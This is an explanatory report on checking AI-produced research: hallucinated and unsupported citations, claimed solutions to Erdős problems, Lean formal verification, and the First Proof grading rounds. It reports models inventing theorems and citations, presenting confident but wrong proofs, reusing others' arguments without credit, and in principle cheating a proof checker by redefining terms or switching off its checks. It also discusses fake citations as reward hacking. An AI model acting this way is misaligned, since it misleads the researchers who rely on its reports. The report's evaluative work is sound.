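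Checking that a cited paper exists takes seconds and a program can do it, while judging whether the paper is sound may take an expert hours. But even the existence check can mislead. Naddaf and Quill's *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* describes how Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts for fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited his work. He did not recognise the reference, whose title only resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Their own check accepted titles that several papers had cited, so an invented reference would pass if enough papers cited it.

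*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example of a real paper cited for a claim it does not support. A model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and gave a PubMed identifier. The identifier worked, but it belonged to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial in its text, so only the identifier was wrong. A reader who checked only that the identifier worked would have become more confident for no good reason. Experts who grade AI-written proofs also find missing or wrong citations.

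A language model can also accurately describe a paper that exists but is worthless. In spring 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly causes sore eyes and dark eyelids after too much blue light from screens. They posted two papers about it on a preprint server and filled them with signs that they were fake. The papers listed a lead author at a university that does not exist, thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, and credited the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation with some of the funding. Microsoft Copilot still called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to blue light. An article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted the article in March 2026.

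A lookup would have found both preprints, and they described the disease as the chatbots did. The chatbots' statements were still hallucinations, but people had fabricated the evidence.

Most unsound papers have no obvious signs of being unsound. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave three AI tools 102 articles about the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. One tool described the plume as a warm, moist layer of air, as several of the articles do. But the 1968 paper that first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool had repeated an error from the literature, and it took an expert reviewer to notice.

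### Invented references with and without search

Language models made up references before ChatGPT was released. In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers. Meta withdrew the demo after three days, when scientists had shown that the model made up papers and credited them to real researchers. Early versions of ChatGPT did the same. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated in tests published in 2023.

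Without search, current models still often fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. Models often gave the right first author and invented the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate but answered only about half of the requests, so roughly one in five of the references it gave was fabricated.

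Some newer models produce more fake references than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models on research-level mathematics without internet access. Those from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, cited far more works than their predecessors. This may be because developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and the models keep citing when they don't have the tools. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) considers a simpler explanation, that a fake citation earns as much reward as a real one if nobody checks citations during training.

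Search greatly reduces fabrication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten search tools, mostly from 2024 and 2025. It counted a web address as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep-research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave 113 addresses per question. When models could test their own links with a short program, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

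Jeong found even less fabrication on unsolved biomedical questions. GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three open models with access to research databases, invented about 35 of 4,863 references, or 0.7%. A first count was more than ten times too high, because the checking program treated temporary refusals by the databases as missing records. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references among about 120 from searches with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of 1% or 2%.

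The risk seems to grow when a user asks for more papers than the model can easily find. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of heart medicine, ChatGPT-5 invented no references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists it invented ten, all after the eleventh entry, and nine of them were on an emerging topic. Open questions, like emerging topics, often have few papers, so asking for twenty studies on one is risky.

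### Real papers that do not support the claim

Search has done much less to reduce this second kind of error. The table gives the share of citations that did not support the model's statement, but each study defined support differently.

| Study | Models | Questions | Unsupported citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 | Unsolved biomedical questions | 10.6% or 15.9%, depending on the judge |
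| Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance* | Ten models, including GPT-5 | Questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities | 30.6% |
| Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read* | GPT-5.6 Luna | Facts that had recently changed | 2.6% of answers |

Jeong's figures are the closest to research advice. At those rates, a list of 40 references would contain, on average, about 0.3 invented papers and four to six real ones that do not support the claims they are cited for. The judges were language models that mostly read only titles and abstracts, and no medical experts have confirmed their verdicts. In a small check, people without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did.

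Seo and colleagues found a rate of 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model and 42.3% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 chose more suitable sources, such as official institutions. The figure from Walters and colleagues is low because they counted a citation only if the page contradicted the answer. Their questions, such as which club a footballer plays for, were also much simpler than research questions.

Their study helps explain how a model can cite a page that contradicts it. With its usual web search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered from the short extracts in the search results 53.6% of the time, without opening a page. In a controlled comparison of seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers written from extracts alone cited a page that contradicted them, compared with 2.3% when the model opened the page it cited. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the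 page was in its prompt. Qwen3-8b, a much smaller model, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt.

A scientist can therefore do better by giving the model the papers and asking for an exact quotation and page number for each claim. When Al Kalbani and colleagues did this, a script could check every quotation. All 100 quotations from Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and all 101 from Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) matched the papers word for word. NotebookLM, Google's tool for questions about uploaded documents, altered 7 of its 101.

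Tools that quoted the articles accurately could still misrepresent them. Of the 102 articles, 84 mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing, but the tools classified between 40% and 79% of these as substantial discussions of it. When asked where the literature agreed, one tool reported "absolute consensus", although it had been instructed not to claim consensus that the articles did not demonstrate. The script could confirm that the quotations appeared in the articles, but the researchers had to read the articles to find these exaggerations.

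## Announced solutions to open mathematical problems

On 12 October 2025, Sebastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) recounts the larger claims that soon followed. Mark Sellke, another mathematician, reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that Bloom's website listed as open. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

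Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about. On the website, "open" means only that Bloom has not seen a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post.

### Correct solutions that were not new

These ten solutions were right, but mathematicians had published them years before. In the post, Weil treated the label "open" as proof that any solution was new.

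Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. That seems unfair, because Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had asked it to search for existing solutions, it named papers that they could read, and the false claim of novelty came from a person. Sellke and Sawhney noticed no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial results.

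Finding the papers was still useful because some were very hard to find. A 1961 paper dealt with problem 1043 in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proof so that Sellke and Sawhney could check it. A 1984 paper settled problem 515 but used different vocabulary and didn't mention Erdős or the problem, so a keyword search would probably have missed it. Finding existing solutions also saves work. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on an Erdős problem before finding that someone had already solved it.

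### What a proof checker does

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. They came from an internal version of Astra, a family of models that was then unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). One solution concerns groups, which describe sets of symmetries. Astra constructed a group that cannot be approximated by shuffling a finite deck of cards, unlike every group that anyone had examined before. The ten also included three of Erdős's problems, and Bloom called these results "big news".

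OpenAI published all ten proofs in Lean, a proof checker. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows. Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. A person or a model writes the statement in Lean's language, using definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. "Even" becomes "twice some whole number".
2. A person or a model writes the proof. If *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m*, then *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*), which is even.
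3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. The step from 2*k* + 2*m* to 2(*k* + *m*), for instance, needs the distributive law, which Mathlib derives from more basic rules.
4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails.
5. Lean can list the axioms, or starting assumptions, that the proof uses. If the writer has skipped a step with the placeholder "sorry", it appears in this list as an extra axiom.

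If a proof passes the proof checker using only the standard axioms, the formal statement follows from those axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how confident the accompanying prose sounds. OpenAI's ten proofs contain no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, so Astra proved ten formal statements.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asked for a Lean proof or disproof of each. A model might also try to cheat the checker by redefining a term so that the conjecture became trivial, assuming the conclusion as an axiom, or switching off the kernel's checks, so they used a stricter checker called Comparator. It compares the statement and its definitions with a trusted copy, then runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in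 which it runs.

### Formal statements that miss the question

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician meant to ask. An invented example uses the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. The two versions below look very similar.

| Version | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended | For every number *n*, there is a prime *p* such that *p* is greater than *n* **and** *p* + 2 is prime. |
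| Mistranslated | For every number *n*, there is a prime *p* such that **if** *p* is greater than *n*, **then** *p* + 2 is prime. |

The mistranslated version is trivially true. For every *n*, *p* = 3 satisfies it because 5 is prime. Lean would accept a very short, correct proof, but that proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

The original question can also be ambiguous. Erdős problem 741 refers to the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. That share may keep rising and falling as one counts higher, so mathematicians distinguish exact, upper and lower density. An AI system disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density remained open. Lean checked both results, but a mathematician had to decide what they meant for Erdős's question.

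*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, warns that a translation can pass Lean's checks, and even be proved, while changing the meaning of the original statement. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, but this is usually much less work than reading the proof. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved a result about the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement takes up only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the original result.

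### OpenAI's 372 results

OpenAI released the zeta function result on 6 October as part of a set of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) assessed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The numbers marked "about" in the lower rows are calculated from percentages in that paper.

| As of 10 October 2026 | Number | Share of the 372 |
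|---|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a released result | 372 | 100% |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 63% |
| Solved in special cases, according to OpenAI | about 100 | 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 | |
| Proofs repaired | 14 | |

At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* put the share of results with formal proofs lower, at about a third. That figure describes the original announcement, and OpenAI may have added some proofs in the first few days afterward. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would keep adding them.

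Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes the three withdrawals, which came within a day of the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction that the same error broke. Lean would have rejected a proof containing such an error. Other results in the release also depend on one another. A 62-page paper argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, but it relies on two other papers from the release. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed those two.

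Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is a very low rate, but a few days is too short to know whether the other manuscripts contain errors. In its catalogue of the computer science results, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". However, the lack of a Lean proof is only weak evidence against a result. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to translate it into Lean, because Mathlib lacks some of the standard results the proof needs.

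### What announcements leave out

The 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%. This rate matters more for unchecked proofs than for the results with Lean proofs, which aren't weakened by the number of earlier attempts. If a model succeeds on one problem in eleven and writes confident proofs for many of the others, most of its unfiltered proofs will be wrong.

The failures also add to the cost. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that finding the ten August solutions would cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model, which later translated the arguments into Lean. For the October release, OpenAI reported an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. If each failed attempt used as much, each success took about 32 hours of computing.

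Adamczewski and Bloom counted every attempt. With a limit of $300 per conjecture, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five. The table shows all of Astra's successes, including repeat solutions of the same conjecture.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
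|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, of which about $4,600 (2%) went on the successful ones. These figures were soon out of date, because OpenAI's October release included papers on at least three of the other 63 conjectures.

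### Cheaper translation into Lean

Until recently, translating a proof into Lean was slow and required considerable mathematical expertise, so mathematicians rarely did it for new results. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of mathematics into formal language, was also unreliable. In a paper published in May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reported that the work was full of errors.

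By early September, Anthropic had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. A large team of AI agents took 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines of code. Experts judged that the formalization worked. On 9 November, Anthropic researchers announced that they could do the same job in 30 hours.

Automatic translation can also settle doubts about human-written proofs. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. By 10 November 2026, the result had a formal proof. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all of them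 minor and correctable.

If these costs keep falling, announcing a solution without a formal proof will become harder to justify, at least in fields that Mathlib covers well. Mathematicians can then spend less time looking for wrong steps and more time reading formal statements, searching for earlier solutions and working out what the proofs mean.

### Checking whether a result is new

A proof checker can verify a proof's logic but cannot establish that the result is new. In 2025, GPT-5 gave the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan a proof that settled one half of a question about error-correcting codes, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the complete answer nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had given the same argument as Alon without mentioning the source.

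After they learned of Alon's paper, they asked GPT-5 Pro in a new query whether the answer was known, and it found the paper. Asking a model to search for earlier work, separately from asking it for a proof, is therefore an easy precaution. A search that finds nothing makes a forgotten solution less likely but does not rule one out. Bloom, Tao and others began to post such failed searches on the Erdős website.

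Even a solution that nobody has published before may contain few new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make exceptions for several problems that mathematicians had worked on for years, including problem 183, one of the ten that Astra solved in August. Experts need time to determine whether a solution contains a new idea or only rearranges old ones.

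Credit for a solution can be disputed even when nobody has found an error in it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its systems had taken 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of BBC reporting, says that Alpöge had heard that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster asked whether their work could have influenced OpenAI's systems, but accused nobody. Checking the proof cannot answer his question, which would require records of what the model had access to in training and while it worked on the problem.

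### Understanding the proofs

Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true, partly so they can use the ideas elsewhere. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that Astra's five solutions are correct, but say that people have not yet properly "digested" them. Bloom began this work with problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how large the numbers in a set must be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. Astra's disproof used matrices, but Bloom found it more natural to use lattices, which are regular grids of points. Bloom's informal accounts are placeholders until experts write full papers.

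The October release made this work much larger. OpenAI summarized the model's reasoning for only ten results, though it promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

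Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, rejects that complaint and compares it to asking the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan who had requested his identities. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects that mathematicians who understand the new ideas could use them in many ways, some of them practical. This is a good argument for reading the papers even where Lean has checked the proofs, and a reason to have expert referees judge, as First Proof does, how well a proof is explained and whether it cites earlier work.

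## First Proof: experts grade proofs of unpublished results

When a model writes a proof in ordinary prose instead of Lean's formal language, an expert in the field has to check it. First Proof, a project that 11 mathematicians started in early 2026, measures how often such proofs are right. It ran three rounds that year, each with ten problems.

Each problem came from the research of a mathematician who had solved it but had not yet put the solution online or presented it in a talk. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that this separates solving a problem from finding an existing solution, which is what GPT-5 had done with the Erdős problems. There is no published answer for a model to remember or look up, so the organisers can let it search the web. Referees also have a human solution for comparison, although a correct proof may take a completely different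 route.

The February problems were mostly lemmas, small results used to prove a larger theorem, with human proofs of roughly five pages or less. First Proof does not test whether a model can choose a good question or invent a useful definition, which its founders consider most of the important work in mathematics.

### February: ten confident proofs, two of them right

The organisers posted the questions on 5 February and kept their own answers encrypted for about a week. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the organisers tested public models, the best of which was then GPT-5.2 Pro. The models produced confident proofs of all ten problems, and two were right. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. An archived copy of a website contained a proof sketch for another problem, but the models could not fill in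 the gaps.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model, still in training, on all ten problems. On 14 February its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the proofs had "a high chance of being correct". Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the count to at least five, with several other proofs still under review. The organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians had convinced the company that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. People at OpenAI had included that proof in the original six, which they chose with feedback from experts.

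These people had also helped the model by suggesting that it retry promising strategies, asking it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and sometimes picking the best of several attempts. The five correct proofs therefore don't show what the model could do alone.

Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia appeared to solve six problems, although experts disagreed about one. Together, the two companies' systems at least partially solved as many as eight. Other groups linked public models to check one another's work for mistakes, but this solved only one problem beyond the two that public models had already solved.

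Checking the proofs was harder than the organisers had expected. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that they found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it was, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said that no human who understood the vocabulary would make such mistakes. Experts usually treat command of the vocabulary as a sign of competence, which misled them with these proofs.

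### June: 39 submissions and 30 referees

For the second round, First Proof ran the tests itself. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the four systems tested: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and three harnesses, which are programs that call models many times and check their work. Each system had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. *Nature* called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

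Thirty experts met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to grade the proofs. The organisers gave the submissions animal names so the referees did not know which system had written which proof. Two or three referees read each proof, and an editorial board combined their reports into a single verdict. One harness, ProofCouncil, had no submission for problem 6 because of server errors, so there were 39 submissions in total.

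| Verdict | Meaning | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A competent mathematician could fix it without a second review | 12 |
| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but the repair needs significant effort | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

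| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" problems, probably because ProofCouncil might well have solved the problem it lost. ProofCouncil's main model earned the top verdict on that problem when queried directly. The Moonshot harness cost 41 times as much as a direct query to the same model but received passing grades on the same number of problems. Technical faults corrupted Momus's run, so its result is weak evidence about Gemini.

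ProofCouncil produced the most impressive proof, on problem 5, which asks whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can have more than one stable long-run pattern of behaviour. The mathematicians who set the problem had taken four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil's proof cost $313, used a different approach and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

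### A partial answer that passed and a complete one that failed

Problem 3 concerns a set of coins, each of which lands heads with probability *p*. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, however many coins there are and however the weights are divided.

A value of 0.4 fails. With three coins of equal weight, one head contributes only 0.33, so at least two heads are necessary. The chance of getting them is

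3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which is less than 0.4.

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had proved that the property holds for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that it might hold up to 1/3, but thought that a proof could be about as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

ProofCouncil gave counterexamples for every *p* above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. It proved the property for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a second family of fractions that appears to be new. It missed the connection to the old conjecture, which would have given it the result for very small *p*. The referees asked for minor revisions.

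ChatGPT 5.5 Pro went further, presenting a proof for the whole range up to 1/3. The proof depended on two lemmas that were not in the papers it cited, and one of them was a slightly stronger form of a conjecture that is still open. Moonshot's proof also depended on two lemmas that its sources did not appear to contain, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. They rejected both proofs. A reader who ranked the three answers by how much of the question they claimed to settle would have put ProofCouncil's below the two wrong ones.

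### Detail on the easy steps, assertion on the hard one

The referees found the same weakness in many other submissions, which handled routine steps in meticulous detail and then passed quickly over the hardest one. Some appealed to "standard arguments" for the key claim, while others cited a paper that did not contain it. The table applies the terms from the first section to four examples.

| Problem | System | What the proof took from a source | What the source contained | Class |
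|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | A theorem equivalent to the problem | No such statement | Fabrication |
| 5 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | A property that holds everywhere | The property almost everywhere | Overclaim |
| 8 | ProofCouncil | A general fact | A special case | Overclaim |
| 10 | Momus | The definition of the central concept | Nothing on it, because the paper came before the concept | Fabrication |

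On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed its "Quoted Theorem" to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem. The invented theorem already contained what the model had to prove, which made the rest of the proof trivial, and all three referees noticed. The error on problem 5 was much less obvious. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions on a negligible set of points, and here those exceptions were the whole difficulty. The "key point" named in the proof was the stronger property, which allows no exceptions. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the mistake.

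The choice of problems may help explain this pattern. A model can learn routine steps from many papers, but the hard step in an unpublished proof may not appear in any. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro may also have contributed. It required either a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement, and included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that followed these instructions but could not prove a step had little choice but to cite something. In all five of its failed attempts, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supported a decisive step with a citation that was wrong or did not settle the point. The round included no comparison of prompts, so we can't tell how much the wording mattered.

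Five of the 22 submissions that did not pass were easier to recognise as failures because they included a statement that they were incomplete. Three came from Momus and one each from ProofCouncil and Moonshot. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 made some progress beyond the existing literature and included a clear statement that it did not reach the result. It received the same verdict as the ChatGPT proof with the invented theorem, although the referees described the difference in their reports.

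The grading was also lenient about attribution. Problem 2 was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had proved in an earlier paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, even reusing his labels for points and lines. Two did not cite him, and the third cited him only as background for a different part. All three passed because, under the rules, a correct and comprehensible proof should get at least "minor revisions" however poor its citations. The referees noted that a journal would probably have rejected one of the submissions immediately for its poor citations.

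### October: wrong proofs could lose points

In the third round, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a missing answer (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*). A submission counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5.

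First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. Siege is a harness from Anthropic, and Humanize runs on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. First Proof's announcement (2026) gives costs for three of the systems. The table's simplified net score gives each correct submission 1 point and every other submission −1.

| System | Main model | Submitted | Correct | Net score | Cost |
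|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with others | 10 | 9 | 8 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 4 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 | −2 | not given |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | not given |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 | −10 | about $2,000 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The leading systems had improved and become cheaper since June, although the two rounds used different problems. Every proof from Humanize contained major errors, and reviewers judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

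Citations were better than in June but still weak. Referees found them adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions, so at least three of its seven correct proofs did not properly credit earlier work. ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, had adequate citations in 7 of 10. Its explanations were weaker, and about a third of its solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

### When declining pays

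If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the threshold for answering is 50%, as on AA-Omniscience, so a system should submit a proof only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If referees gave wrong proofs some credit, so that they scored −0.5 on average, the threshold would fall to one third.

Siege declined problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10. On the simple scale, declining was the better choice if it would have solved no more than two of them. ProofCouncil solved four of the five and GPT-6 Astra solved at least two, so most of these problems were within reach of AI, but Siege used a different model. The best evidence is Siege's record on the five problems it attempted, three of which it proved correctly. If it submitted the proofs that seemed most reliable, its success rate on the others would probably have been below 60%, so declining was probably reasonable.

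Siege was still not very reliable when it did answer, and only three of its five proofs were correct. GPT-6 Astra was right on 70% of the problems without declining any. Siege compares better with MerLean, which submitted ten proofs and got four right. A mathematician checking all of MerLean's proofs would have to read twice as many as with Siege for one more correct proof.

First Proof's headline figure does not reflect this difference. Its announcement ranks systems by the number of problems they solved, which puts MerLean ahead of Siege and gives a declined problem the same zero as a mistake. A developer who wants to rank highly in the announcement still has a reason to answer every problem. Publishing the net score just as prominently would make the negative scoring more effective.

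### Using models as referees

First Proof needed about 30 experts to grade each of the last two rounds. A model could read far more proofs, but one that writes good proofs doesn't necessarily grade them well. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) points out that a version of Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 but was right only half the time when it graded olympiad proofs.

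They suspected that part of the difficulty was length, because a model that reads a whole proof at once has to keep track of every assumption. Their method divides the work:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a series of short blocks. Each block states its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them in ordinary language.
2. The model checks each block separately, taking the blocks it depends on as correct.
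3. Another call to the model reviews the reported errors and decides which ones matter.
4. The whole process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

The first step exposes the kind of gap that the June referees found. A block that depends on a published theorem must state the theorem's assumptions, so the checker can test whether the proof has established them. This step does not guarantee that the theorem exists, since the checker may accept an invented citation.

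Barkallah and colleagues tested the block method on 16 proofs from the June round, in which the referees had marked 24 errors. They compared it with asking a model to judge the whole proof directly. The block method had higher recall (the share of real errors that the grader finds) at every level of precision (the share of reported errors that are real). It also did better on research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. On 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the block method raised fewer false alarms.

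These results favour the block method over direct judging, but they do not show that it could replace a referee. Sixteen proofs are a small sample. False alarms are also hard to count in research proofs, because a reported error that nobody had marked may be the grader's mistake or a real problem that the humans missed.

Running the check several times catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs. Suppose a single run has a 50% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct one. If the runs were independent, the results would be as follows.

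| Number of runs | Flawed proofs caught | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% |
| 8 | more than 99% | 57% |

In practice both columns would rise more slowly, because a model tends to repeat its verdicts, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it graded answers about solar cells.

A second study measured how well models review their own work. Jiang and colleagues built Ansatz, a harness in which several copies of a model propose intermediate results and a separate copy checks them. They tried a version without the separate checker on the June problems. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the results it had submitted itself and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed 206 of the results that had passed and rejected 20, or about 10%. This review also overturned a claimed solution of problem 5.

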